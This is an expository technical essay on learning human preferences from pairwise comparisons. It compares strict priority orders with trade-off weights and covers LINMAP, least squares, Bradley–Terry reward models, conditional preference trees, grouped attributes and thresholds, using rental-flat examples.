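Fitting trade-off weights to someone with strict priorities seems safer than the reverse mistake, because weights can reproduce a strict order exactly when the attributes are yes/no. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 do this for four attributes, so the error can in principle fall to zero. However, fitting methods can have difficulty finding such weights. One standard method usually finds little more than the top priority. Least squares can recover the whole order under favourable conditions, but it needs far more comparisons than a method that assumes strict priorities. The model behind most AI systems trained on human comparisons can rank every flat correctly and still badly misestimate how sure the person is.

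### A method that stops at the top priority

In their simulations, Kohli and Jedidi fitted weights with LINMAP, a method that Srinivasan and Shocker published in 1973. LINMAP finds the weights that least contradict the person's answers. If the flat that the person turned down has the higher total, the excess counts as error, but a tie adds no error.

When the simulated customers had strict priorities and made no mistakes, LINMAP gave a weight to the most important attribute and zero to all the others. The flat example shows why this can happen. With a weight on safe alone, the safe flat correctly wins in 64 of the 120 pairs, and the other 56 tie. The total error is already zero, so changing the weights can't reduce it. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 also give zero error, but nothing in the method favours them.

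In 160 runs with 5% or 20% of the comparisons randomly reversed, LINMAP still found only one attribute in 53% of cases and only two in a further 17%. When Kohli and Jedidi ranked the attributes by LINMAP's weights, the average tau with the true order was 0.48, compared with 0.87 for the greedy algorithm. LINMAP's average fell from 0.61 with 5% of comparisons reversed to 0.34 with 20%. For customers who did make trade-offs, the ranking of LINMAP's weights for individual attribute values had an average tau of 0.81 with the true ranking.

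LINMAP also matched fewer of the strict customers' answers than a priority order did.

| Attributes | Products | Strict order, 5% reversed | LINMAP, 5% reversed | Strict order, 20% reversed | LINMAP, 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 94% | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 95% | 76% | 79% | 63% |
| 8 | 24 | 95% | 72% | 80% | 72% |
| 8 | 32 | 91% | 50% | 64% | 49% |

Since suitable weights exist, the gaps come from the fitting method. Ties probably explain much of the loss. If the top attribute has two values and splits 32 products evenly, 240 of the 496 pairs tie on it, and a weight on that attribute alone cannot predict which product the person prefers in any of those pairs.

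Kohli and Jedidi blame the method's assumption that the sizes of the weights mean something, when infinitely many sets of weights fit a strict order. But the flat example suggests a narrower cause, that the method doesn't penalize ties. Suppose the learner instead requires the chosen flat to lead by at least one point in every pair, and keeps the weights as small as possible. Cheap then gets a weight of 1, near 2, quiet 4 and safe 8, because each weight has to be one more than the sum of the smaller ones. If some answers are wrong, no weights can meet every requirement, and the learner has to decide how much to penalize each violation.

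Orders taken from weights also did poorly on real people. For the 28 laptop students who seemed to treat some values as equal, Kohli and Jedidi fitted weights to the ratings by regression and turned them into a strict order. This order's average tau with the students' own rankings of the laptops was 0.65, against 0.88 for the greedy algorithm's order, and it didn't fit any student better than the greedy order did. The comparison favours the greedy algorithm because it chooses its order to fit these same rankings, and nobody knows these students' true priorities. Still, the comparison does show that a learner who wants a priority order should fit one directly.

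### When least squares works

Kohli and Jedidi also argue against least squares, the usual way to fit weights in a regression, because it treats answers as measurements on a scale with equal steps. In one simple case it nevertheless finds the strict order. Suppose half of all flats have each attribute, independently of the others, and the learner sees random pairs. For each pair, let

- dᵢ be +1 if only the first flat has attribute i, −1 if only the second has it, and 0 if they agree;
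- y be +1 if the person picks the first flat and −1 if the person picks the second, with a coin toss if the flats are identical.

Least squares chooses the weights that bring w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ as close as possible to y, measured by the average squared difference. Because the attributes are independent and each favours either flat equally often, we can work out each weight separately. With unlimited data, it is

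wᵢ = (average of y × dᵢ) / (average of dᵢ²).

The bottom of this fraction is the share of pairs that differ on attribute i, which is 1/2. For the top, there are two cases. If the flats differ on any attribute ranked above i, that attribute decides the choice, and attribute i is as likely to favour the rejected flat as the chosen one. These pairs average out to zero. If the flats agree on everything above i, which has probability 2^−(i−1), and differ on i, then attribute i decides and y × dᵢ is 1. The top is therefore 2^−(i−1) × 1/2, and

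wᵢ = 2^−(i−1).

The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each is the share of comparisons in which the person gets as far down the order as that attribute. The weights narrowly meet the condition for strict priority. With n attributes, each weight exceeds the sum of those below it by 2^−(n−1), which is 1/8 for four attributes and 1/512 for ten.

With a finite sample, random error hides the lowest priorities first. The error in a low-ranked weight is about 0.8/√m for m comparisons, whatever the rank, while the weights halve with each step down the ranking. With 500 comparisons the typical error is 0.037, which is larger than the sixth weight. For ten attributes, the table shows how often weights fitted to 500 error-free comparisons put two neighbouring attributes in the right order.

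| Ranks | True weights | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.250 and 0.125 | 99% |
| 4 and 5 | 0.125 and 0.063 | 89% |
| 5 and 6 | 0.063 and 0.031 | 73% |
| 6 and 7 | 0.031 and 0.016 | 62% |
| 9 and 10 | 0.004 and 0.002 | 52% |

A learner that fits trade-off weights by least squares needs about 950,000 random comparisons to be 95% sure of ordering the last two attributes, because it has to detect a tiny difference between two averages. If it assumes strict priority instead, 6,200 are enough for the whole order. Each extra attribute roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed with least squares, but only doubles it when the learner assumes strict priority.

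Prediction suffers much less. By a rough calculation, the weights from 500 comparisons get only about 3% of new comparisons wrong.

The even split is the best case for independent yes/no attributes, since two random flats can't differ on such an attribute more than half the time. If 90% of flats have each attribute, two random flats agree on any one attribute 82% of the time, and by the same derivation the weights approach 1, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.55. These weights no longer describe strict priority, because the last three add up to 2.04 and so wrongly predict that the person will take 0111 over 1000. They get 9 of the 120 pairs wrong however much data the learner has. The weights are still in the right order, though, so a learner with plenty of data could avoid all mistakes by using only the order.

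### The Bradley–Terry model

Least squares ignores the fact that an answer can only be one flat or the other. Most recent work uses the *Bradley–Terry model* instead, which gives every alternative a score and turns the lead of one over another into a probability:

P(person picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b)).

With equal scores, each alternative has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the leader a 73% chance, two points 88% and three points 95%. The learner chooses the scores that make the person's actual answers most probable. If the score is a weighted sum of attributes, this is the logistic regression that Şimşek and Buckmann used.

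AI developers use the model to train *reward models*, programs that score an AI system's responses so that further training can steer the system towards higher-scoring ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) both call the model the most common basis for training reward models. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it is best read as a local approximation, not as a claim that human values really are a single number.

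Suppose a tenant with strict priorities never makes a mistake. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 rank every pair of flats correctly, but the closest flats are only one point apart, so the model gives the tenant's choice between them a probability of 73%, even though that choice is certain. Doubling all the weights raises this to 88%, and multiplying the original weights by five raises it to 99.3%. Scaling the weights up always improves the fit, so there is no best set of weights and the scale grows without limit.

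The same thing happens with anyone whose answers fit some set of weights perfectly, including a person who makes trade-offs. But people who weigh attributes against each other may well hesitate when two totals are close, and the scale then settles at a level that reflects how often they hesitate. A tenant with strict priorities may not hesitate. The choice between 1000 and 0111 is the closest call in the model, but to this tenant it is a choice between a safe flat and an unsafe one.

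For every answer to have a probability of at least 95%, the smallest lead has to be about 2.9 points. The top weight must then be at least 24 for four attributes and about 1,500 for ten.

Learners usually stop the scale from growing by *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large weights. Suppose the learner sees all 120 pairs once, with no mistakes, and maximises the log-probability of the answers minus half the sum of the squared weights. The weights are then about 3.77, 1.99, 1.01 and 0.51. They still rank every flat correctly, but the weight on safe exceeds the other three combined by only 0.26 points, compared with about 0.5 if the weights had kept the proportions 8:4:2:1. The model gives the tenant a 56% chance of choosing 1000 over 0111, although the tenant always chooses 1000.

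The penalty limits the top priority's weight most because it grows with the square of a weight, while raising the top weight improves the fit only a little, since most pairs that "safe" decides are already close to certain. With a random sample of pairs instead of all 120, a lead as small as 0.26 could easily disappear, and the learner would then classify the tenant as someone who makes trade-offs.

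### The same error rate on every question

If the tenant makes mistakes at the same rate on every question, the scale stops growing, but no scores fit the answers. Suppose the tenant clicks on the wrong flat 10% of the time. To predict this, the model needs 1000 to lead 0100 by 2.2 points and 0100 to lead 0010 by the same amount. Then 1000 leads 0010 by 4.4 points, so the model predicts that the tenant will get that question wrong only 1.2% of the time instead of 10%.

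Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for choice probabilities to fit the model. There must be a positive number h for each alternative such that, for every pair that people compare,

P(a over b) / P(b over a) = h(a) / h(b).

At a 10% error rate, the ratio on the left is 9 for every pair. But going from 1000 to 0010 by way of 0100 multiplies two of these ratios, so the condition requires 81. Error-free answers fail the condition too, because they would require dividing by zero.

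Constant errors conflict with the model for any ranking of three or more alternatives, whether or not the person's priorities are strict. They are more plausible when priorities are strict, because a single attribute decides each question. If the tenant is more likely to make a mistake when two flats match on the top attributes and a low-ranked one decides, the errors will vary, but there is no reason for them to vary as the model requires.

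Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a fit. If the preferred and rejected alternatives come from two separate sources, drawn independently for the same question, the probabilities always satisfy the condition. A developer could arrange this by having one program write good responses and another write bad ones. When a tenant chooses between two random flats, however, the chosen and rejected flats are not independent, because a tenant with strict priorities who turns down 1110 must have chosen 1111.

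### What the fit converges to

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when a learner fits the model even though the model is wrong, the fit approaches the set of probabilities closest to the true ones that the model can produce. They measure closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average counts each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the same tenant can end up with different fitted weights in a different market.

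For the tenant with a 10% error rate, if all 120 pairs come up equally often, the closest weights are about 2.69, 1.43, 0.73 and 0.36. The learner would approach these weights as the number of answers grew.

| Pair | Tenant picks the first flat | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 or 0111 | 90% | 54% |
| 0010 or 0001 | 90% | 59% |
| 1000 or 0000 | 90% | 94% |
| 1111 or 0000 | 90% | 99.5% |

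The fit again ranks all sixteen flats correctly, which is enough for a learner who only wants to know which flat the tenant prefers. But its probabilities would mislead a learner into treating 1000 against 0111 as nearly a coin toss, even though that comparison reveals the tenant's firmest priority, and into being too confident about pairs where one flat has a large lead.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on artificial data with 16 items. They used one set of choice probabilities that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and another that they altered so that it did not fit but had the same closest Bradley–Terry match. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the scores learned from both sets approached the same target. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that fitted the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the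 set that did not. More data did not remove the remaining error. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but the size of the error depends on how they altered the probabilities, and they did not test strict priorities.

Their theory also shows that the fit converges faster when the gaps between scores are large and the comparisons link the alternatives well, which they call connectivity. Large gaps are hard to achieve with strict priorities. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 space sixteen flats evenly, which is the best possible spacing on a scale of that length, but each extra attribute doubles the number of flats that must fit on the same scale. In the experiments, scores had to lie between −1 and 1, so the highest probability the model could give any answer was 88%.

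The bound on the error of the learned scores assumes such a limit, and it includes a division by a constant that shrinks as the permitted scores grow. For sixteen flats one point apart, the constant is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the bound more than three million times larger. A learner may do much better than this worst case, but the bound guarantees little here.

Connectivity matters because low priorities affect a choice only when the alternatives match on everything more important. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point about reward models: if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn a coarse distinction and miss a subtle one. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested them on general-purpose responses. Two of the sets focus on safety, and the models trained on them got 74% and 75%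 of the test comparisons right. A third set had smaller gaps between scores but better coverage of the test comparisons, and its model got 78% right. The fourth set came from the same collection as the test, and its model got 82% right.

Reward models usually learn from many people at once, which adds another complication. Suppose three tenants have the strict orders safe, quiet, near; quiet, near, safe; and near, safe, quiet, all with cheap last. If the learner pools their answers, the three leading attributes get equal weights, by symmetry. These weights describe someone who counts advantages, which none of the three tenants does. Halpern and colleagues propose learning several reward functions instead of one, so that the share of functions that score a response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. Their method addresses disagreement between people rather than the strictness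 of anyone's priorities, and it doesn't try to identify who holds which view.

### Learning rewards for several objectives

Recent studies of learning with several objectives mostly start from trade-offs rather than strict priorities. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a separate reward for each objective and fits them with the Bradley–Terry model. It proves that maximising the learned reward gives the best behaviour if the reward matches the teacher's preferences perfectly. That condition is hard to meet when the teacher has strict priorities.

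*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots on the preferences of several teachers with different objectives, such as speed and low energy use. The scripted teachers choose by a weighted sum of objectives, so they make trade-offs by definition. In a test with a running robot, the two most one-sided teachers each gave one objective a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and they favoured opposite objectives. For both teachers, the method achieved over 90% of the return it achieved with access to their true rewards.

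A weight of 0.9 is not strict priority when the objectives vary continuously. A teacher with these weights accepts a loss of one unit on the main objective for a gain of more than nine units on the other. The result shows that the method can handle strongly lopsided trade-offs, but not what it would do with a teacher who accepts no trade-off at all. Adikari and colleagues also had two human teachers, both co-authors, judge 200 pairs of short videos each. One teacher favoured fast movement and the other calm movement. This tested whether the method works with human feedback, not whether either teacher's priorities were strict.

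*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) does use a strict ranking. In its driving task, a person compares two stretches of driving and gives the most serious reason for preferring one. Reasons about other cars outrank reasons about grass, and a default reason comes last. Only the most serious reason determines how strongly the label favours the chosen stretch, and the program then trains a reward model on these labels.

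Such labels can keep the scale from growing without limit. With a label of 0.95, for example, the fit is best when the preferred option leads by about 2.9 points. But if every comparison with the same reason gets the same label, the labels resemble a constant error rate, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot match exactly. The learned reward is also still a single score, so it preserves the ranking of reasons only if the most serious one outweighs everything below it. The labels encourage this but do not guarantee it.

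A single score is even harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies agents that make a series of decisions with uncertain results, and identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent strict priorities. In that case, the agent needs a list of rewards that it compares in order.

Weights that reproduce all 120 answers about known flats can still give the wrong advice when the learner is unsure whether a flat is safe. Suppose one flat has a 91% chance of being safe and no other advantage, while another has a 90% chance and is also quiet, near and cheap. A tenant who puts the chance of safety strictly first takes the first flat. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, however, its expected score is 7.3, against 14.2 for the second. Safety would need a weight above 700 to reverse this, and above 7,000 if the chances differed by only a tenth of a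 percentage point. As with a continuous safety rating, no fixed weight is large enough for every case.

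## Models between strict priority and free trade-offs

Some people's judgements fit neither a single priority order nor a set of weights. A learner can relax strict priority in several ways, most of which take at most about twice as many questions as a plain order. The learner needs far more questions if the person's priorities may depend on everything else about the alternatives. With ten yes/no attributes, finding such priorities exactly takes at least 1,770 questions chosen by the learner, compared with 32 for a plain order. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below assume that the person makes no mistakes and that the learner does not know in advance which value of each attribute the person prefers.

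### Priorities that depend on other attributes

Booth and colleagues describe a computer buyer who prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, she considers colour next and prefers yellow, because she doesn't want to be seen in a meeting with the usual black laptop. Among desktops, she cares more about the DVD drive than the colour, and she prefers black. Both her order of priorities and her preferred colour depend on the type of computer.

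A *lexicographic preference tree* represents such a person. The most important attribute, here the type of computer, is at the top. Below it the tree splits into one branch for laptops and one for desktops, and each branch has its own next attribute and preferred direction. To compare two computers, the buyer follows the branches that match both until she reaches an attribute where they differ.

A tenant who puts safety first can have the same kind of preferences. Among safe flats, the tenant wants quiet, then near, then cheap. Among unsafe flats, the tenant looks at rent first, then prefers a lively street to a quiet one, because having people around is reassuring, and looks at distance last. The best plain order gets 14 of the 120 pairs (11.7%) wrong. Trade-off weights do no better, because they also must rank two safe flats the same way as the matching two unsafe ones.

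To learn the tree, the learner runs the halving search separately in each branch. After finding that safety comes first, it looks for the second priority among safe flats, then again among unsafe ones. With four attributes, a full tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 points at which an attribute can decide, and with ten it has 1,023. The formulas of Booth and colleagues give these minimum numbers of questions.

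| What may depend on higher-ranked attributes | Four attributes | Ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 32 |
| The order | 14 | 757 |
| The preferred directions | 20 | 1,045 |
| Both | 25 | 1,770 |

The halving search needs at most 25 questions for four attributes and 1,855 for ten.

Most of these questions achieve very little. With ten attributes, 512 of them are at the bottom of the tree, where each one settles a single pair out of 523,776. If the goal is only good prediction, the learner can stop after the top four levels, which take at most 63 questions. If the attributes are independent and split evenly, two random flats agree on all four attributes along their branch one time in 16. If the learner guesses in those cases, it gets about 3% of all comparisons wrong.

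A learner given random comparisons cannot focus on the top of the tree in this way. Booth and colleagues prove that the VC dimension, which is n for plain orders, rises to 2ⁿ − 1 when the directions are conditional. For ten attributes, it rises from 10 to 1,023.

With four attributes, we can find 15 comparisons for which every pattern of answers is possible. For each of the 15 points in the tree, we choose a pair of flats that is decided at that point. The direction of preference at each point can be set independently, so the answers can form any pattern. This is impossible with 16 comparisons. If we draw a dot for each of the 16 flats and a line for each comparison, some of the lines must form a closed loop. One pattern of answers would then have the tenant prefer each flat in the loop to the next, all the way round, which no ranking allows.

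The same argument applies to any model that ranks the flats, so by this measure conditional priorities are as hard to learn as a ranking the learner assumes nothing about. Under the counting formula for random comparisons, they need somewhat fewer comparisons than such a ranking, but the number is still high. With the usual 5% allowances, it is about 24,600 for ten attributes, against 501 for a plain order. Booth and colleagues point out that decision trees have a VC dimension of the same order, yet programs learn them very successfully in practice.

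The greedy method can still find a tree that fits every answer when one exists, with one surprising exception. Suppose the learner lets the order vary between branches but assumes that the preferred directions are the same everywhere. A buyer gives four answers:

- a yellow laptop with a DVD writer over a black one with a reader;
- a yellow laptop with a writer over a yellow one with a reader;
- a black desktop with a reader over a yellow one with a writer;
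- a black desktop with a writer over a yellow one with a reader.

These answers fit a buyer who always prefers black and always prefers a writer, but puts the drive first for laptops and colour first for desktops. A greedy learner that starts with the laptops may rank colour first there and conclude that the buyer prefers yellow, since neither laptop answer contradicts this. It then cannot fit the desktop answers, which both favour black but disagree about the drive. Booth and colleagues prove that deciding whether any tree of this kind fits a set of answers is NP-complete. If the directions may also differ between branches, the problem becomes easy again, because a choice in one branch no longer restricts the others.

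### Limiting the conditions

Few people have 1,023 separate preferences about ten attributes, so a learner can usually assume a much smaller tree. If only the top attribute changes the rest, as for the computer buyer and the tenant above, the learner has to find the top attribute and two plain orders of the other nine. This takes at least 60 questions, and the halving search needs at most 65. About 880 random comparisons are enough for the usual prediction guarantee.

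A model can also keep a single order but let each attribute's preferred direction depend on at most one higher-ranked attribute. The attribute at rank j then has two possible fixed directions and two ways of depending on each of the j − 1 attributes above it, which makes 2j possibilities. Multiplying over all ranks gives 2ⁿ × n! sets of directions for each order, compared with 2ⁿ in a plain model. For ten attributes, the minimum number of questions rises from 32 to 54, and the number of random comparisons rises from 501 to about 800.

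Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, show how the VC dimension grows as the limit loosens. They study a related model, the *CP-net*, which records whether the person prefers quiet or noisy, all else being equal, and which other attributes this depends on. It does not say whether quiet outranks near. If each direction depends on at most k other attributes, the dimension is at least

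(n − k) × 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1.

For ten attributes this gives 10 when k is 0, 19 when k is 1, 35 when k is 2, and 1,023 when k is 9, meaning each direction may depend on all the other attributes. The result also holds for priority orders with conditional directions, because it uses only pairs that differ on a single attribute, and the priority order doesn't affect those.

Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, give a quick way to find an attribute that affects the direction of a preference. Suppose flats are described by ten attributes, and a tenant prefers the quiet flat in one pair and the noisy flat in another, where the flats within each pair differ only in noise. At least one of the other nine attributes must have reversed the preference. The learner builds a third pair that matches the first on about half of these attributes and the second on the rest,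 and asks which flat the tenant prefers. The answer shows which half to search next. Repeating this finds a relevant attribute in at most four questions, or at most ten if there are a thousand attributes.

Their method needs someone to notice when the model is wrong. In their example, a domestic robot lays out clothes for its owner, who changes one item if she dislikes the combination. Each change shows the robot that its model is wrong, and the robot then asks a few questions to find out why. Six attributes describe each outfit, but only the colours of her jacket, trousers and shirt matter to her, and the shirt colour she prefers depends on the other two colours. The robot needs at most nine checks of its whole model, counting the last one, which finds nothing wrong, and six direct questions.

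Direct questions are less efficient without corrections. Alanazi and colleagues argue that no method using direct questions alone can keep the number of questions nearly independent of the number of irrelevant attributes. A learner that has asked about quiet streets only in safe areas has no evidence that the tenant feels differently about them in other areas. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that corrections alone are not enough either, because each correction in an unhelpful series may rule out very few models.

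A learner can also start with a small tree and add branches only as needed. The greedy method of Booth and colleagues splits a branch only if the remaining answers involve both values of the attribute, so the tree never has more branches than there are answers. They also suggest making only the first one or two levels conditional. Extra branches matter more when the learner works from records of past choices, because Fargier and colleagues' bound on the number of records needed grows with the square of the number of branches.

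Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes*, let a tree stop early and leave some alternatives tied. They tested their methods on 12 data sets adapted from classification problems such as rating cars. Greedy orders without conditions, trained on 250 comparisons, got more than 85% of new comparisons right on six of the data sets, and 95.5% on the best. Adding conditions therefore has limited room to improve accuracy on data like these. A majority vote among many small trees, each learned from a random part of the data, was generally more accurate than a single tree.

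### Attributes that share a rank

Some people refuse to compromise on one thing but make trade-offs among the rest. A tenant with weights of 20 for safe, 6 for quiet, 4 for near and 3 for cheap always takes a safe flat over an unsafe one, but near and cheap together outweigh quiet. A *grouped* model fits this tenant exactly by putting safe alone in the first rank and the other three attributes in the second, where the tenant trades them off against each other.

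If the learner knows which direction is better on each attribute and that safety comes first, allowing trade-offs among the other three attributes adds only one question in the worst case. A strict order of those three has six possibilities, and finding the right one can take three questions. Weights allow 12 rankings, and finding the right one can take four. The learner sorts the three attributes by weight, then asks whether the heaviest outweighs the other two together.

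*Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Bräuning and Hüllermeier, 2016) allows any ranking within a group of attributes, not just those that weights can produce. A group of two yes/no attributes has four combinations of values, which a person can rank in 24 ways. A group of three has eight combinations, which can be ranked in 40,320 ways. The minimum number of questions therefore depends heavily on group size.

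| Grouping of ten attributes | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|
| Each attribute on its own | 32 |
| Five groups of two | 40 |
| Two groups of five | 244 |
| One group of ten | about 8,800 |

Grouping attributes in pairs requires few extra judgements and captures many interactions between two attributes. For example, a tenant could want either a quiet flat far from work or a lively one nearby, and dislike the other two combinations. A single group of all ten attributes can express any ranking of the 1,024 flats, so the model no longer ranks attributes by priority. Bräuning and Hüllermeier therefore limit the size of a group.

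The learner also has to discover which attributes belong together. Fargier and colleagues give an algorithm that tries every way of dividing the attributes into small groups, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Bräuning and Hüllermeier shorten the search by first building a small tentative tree from single attributes, then considering groups only among the attributes in that tree. This can miss two attributes that matter only in combination, since neither would look useful on its own.

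Learning a model with groups also takes far more data when the learner has only past choices. For ten attributes, the bound of Fargier and colleagues rises from 43,800 records to about 734,000 when groups can contain up to two attributes.

Bräuning and Hüllermeier compared their program, which allows conditions and groups of two, with an earlier one that learns a plain order. On ten data sets with two classes, such as good and bad credit risks, they measured how often each program ranked a member of the better class above a member of the worse one. The earlier program did better on four data sets, by less than two percentage points. Their program did better on the other six, by about 10 to 34 points on four of them.

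Across the ten data sets, the flexible model averaged 84% and the plain order 76%. But the plain program scored only 45% on one of them, worse than tossing a coin, so part of the gap may come from how it chooses the order. *Naive Bayes*, a standard method that resembles a trade-off rule in that it adds up the evidence from each attribute separately, averaged 87% and did best on seven of the ten. These tasks involved classes rather than anyone's preferences, so the results show only that conditions and groups can improve strict priority where a plain order fits badly, and that simple addition often does better still.

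### Differences too small to count

A tenant who puts safety first may still ignore a tiny difference in crime rates. Under this *threshold* rule, the tenant decides on an attribute only if the difference is large enough, and otherwise moves on to the next attribute. The rule avoids the absurd result that, for someone who puts rent first, a one-cent saving outweighs everything else. But it can also lead a person to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

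Suppose safety and quiet each have a rating from 0 to 2. Safety comes first, but the tenant ignores a 1-point difference in safety. In the table, the first number is safety and the second is quiet.

| Flats | Difference in safety | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) or (1,1) | 1, ignored | Quiet | (0,2) |
| (1,1) or (2,0) | 1, ignored | Quiet | (1,1) |
| (0,2) or (2,0) | 2 | Safety | (2,0) |

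The tenant prefers (0,2) to (1,1), (1,1) to (2,0), and (2,0) to (0,2). No ranking, set of weights or other score fits these choices. A learner that tries to find the best flat by comparing two and then comparing the winner with the third will always choose the flat it left out of the first comparison.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky described this rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* and looked for such circles in choices between simple gambles. Some participants took the higher prize when the chances of winning were nearly equal, but the better chance when the chances differed widely. He had selected the participants in his main experiment because they showed signs of this pattern, so we cannot estimate from his results how common it is.

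Treating some values as equal, as many students in Kohli and Jedidi's laptop study seemed to do, does not make preferences circular. If ratings of 1 and 2 both count as safe and 0 does not, every flat is either safe or unsafe. The drawback is that the cut-off is arbitrary, since the step from 0 to 1 matters but the step from 1 to 2 does not.

Finding thresholds takes few questions if the learner already knows the order and the directions. Suppose each of ten attributes has a rating from 0 to 9. The learner offers one flat that leads by 5 points on safety and another that is as much better as possible on everything else. If the tenant takes the safer flat, a lead of 5 is enough to decide the choice, and the learner tries a smaller lead next, otherwise a larger one. There are nine possible thresholds, so four questions are enough to find the right one. The lowest-ranked attribute needs no threshold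 because there is no attribute below it to decide the choice instead. The other nine need at most 36 extra questions in total. Learning the order, directions and thresholds together takes at least 61 questions.

A person who makes trade-offs may also give up a small lead on safety, so seeing someone do this does not establish that they have a threshold. To test for one, the learner should keep the lead on safety fixed and vary what the other flat offers. If the person has a threshold of 2, a lead of 2 always decides the choice and a lead of 1 never does. If the person uses weights, the choice depends on how much better the other flat is in other respects. Circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would rule out weights if the person never made mistakes. But someone who tossed a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a circle a quarter of the time, so the learner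 should repeat the comparisons and look for circles that keep going in the same direction.

### Near-ties in measured outcomes

Thresholds also help when the learner knows the person's priorities but has to measure the options. Xue and colleagues study this setting. Each observation of an option measures every objective, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The learner keeps observing until it is confident about which option the person would prefer.

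With two options, the number of observations depends on how far the true differences are from ones that would reverse the choice. Let d₁ be the first option's lead on the top objective, d₂ its lead on the next, and D the shortest distance from these leads to a reversal. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs on average at least

(8 / D²) × (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ)

observations in total. At 95% confidence, everything after the first bracket comes to 2.65.

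Under strict priority, reversing the lead on the top objective is enough to reverse the choice, so D is d₁ and the first factor is 8/d₁². Suppose one flat leads by 0.1 on safety and by 1 on quiet. The learner needs at least about 2,120 observations, nearly all of them to settle a difference in safety that the tenant might not notice. If the lead on safety were 0.01, it would need at least about 212,000. The large lead on quiet does not reduce either number, even though both leads favour the same flat.

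A tenant who gives safety and quiet equal weight is much easier to advise. The total lead is 1.1, and reversing it requires a larger change (D² = 1.1²/2 = 0.605), so the minimum falls to about 35 observations. By the same formula, a threshold on safety has a similar effect.

| Rule | D² | Minimum observations |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 0.01 | 2,120 |
| Strict priority, safety differences below 0.5 ignored | 0.36 | 59 |
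| Equal weights | 0.605 | 35 |
| Strict priority, same flat known to be better on both | 1.01 | 21 |

The last row uses another result from Xue and colleagues. If the learner knows in advance that one of the two flats is better on every objective, evidence that a flat is quieter is also evidence that it is safer. Seeing both readings favour the same flat is not enough without that prior knowledge.

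These minimums apply to every method, and practical methods can need far more observations. Xue and colleagues prove that their procedure gets close to the minimum when the required confidence is extremely high. At 95% confidence, the procedure took 133 observations on average in a simulated case where the minimum was 7.

Other studies of strict priorities, including work by Xue and colleagues from 2025, limit the total loss while the learner is still experimenting, rather than the time it takes to reach a confident choice. Near-ties look less serious by that measure, because each wrong choice loses the person very little on the top objective. The loss on other objectives may be larger. In this example, choosing the wrong flat loses 0.1 on safety but 1 on quiet.

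### Free weights

If the learner drops strict priority and allows any weights, predicting choices becomes only slightly harder, but finding the exact ranking of the flats becomes much harder.

Learning the exact ranking takes more questions because weights allow so many rankings. Suppose the learner has settled the weights of k attributes and adds one more. The ranking now depends on how the new weight compares with every lead that the other attributes can give one flat over another. Each attribute can favour one flat, favour the other or make no difference, so there are 3ᵏ possible leads. One is zero, and half of the rest are positive. The new weight can fall below all the positive leads, above them all, or between two neighbouring ones, so it has (3ᵏ + 1)/2 possible positions, each of which produces a different ranking.

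For four attributes with known directions, multiplying these numbers gives at least 1 × 2 × 5 × 14 = 140 rankings. The true number is higher, at 336, because the positions available to later attributes depend on the earlier weights. For ten attributes there are at least 9 × 10¹⁸ rankings, so the learner needs at least 63 questions, compared with 22 for a priority order. For twenty attributes the minimum is 283 questions, compared with 62. The minimum grows roughly with n² for weights and with n log n for priority orders.

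Many of those questions would compare two flats with almost equal totals, and few tenants would care which one they got. Random comparisons are enough to predict most other choices. The boundaries between rankings limit the number of possible rankings to about 2¹¹⁶ for ten attributes with unknown directions. The usual guarantee then requires about 1,700 random comparisons by the counting formula, compared with 501 for a priority order. The real difference is probably smaller, because the two models have the same VC dimension.

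A learner can predict a person's answers well and still not know the weights. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik show that random comparisons let a learner predict answers efficiently, but that for many sources of pairs they do not determine the weights, even when the person makes no mistakes. In the flat example, if quiet, near and cheap have weights of 6, 3 and 2, any weight for safe between 9 and 11 gives the same answers to all 120 questions.

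Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik also show that a learner who chooses the questions can recover the weights efficiently when attributes are finely graded. For example, the learner can ask how large an improvement in safety makes up for losing a quiet street, halving the range of possible answers with each comparison. Ten questions narrow the ratio of two weights to about a thousandth of its original range. For ten attributes, that means 90 questions once the learner knows the direction of each preference and which attribute has the largest weight.

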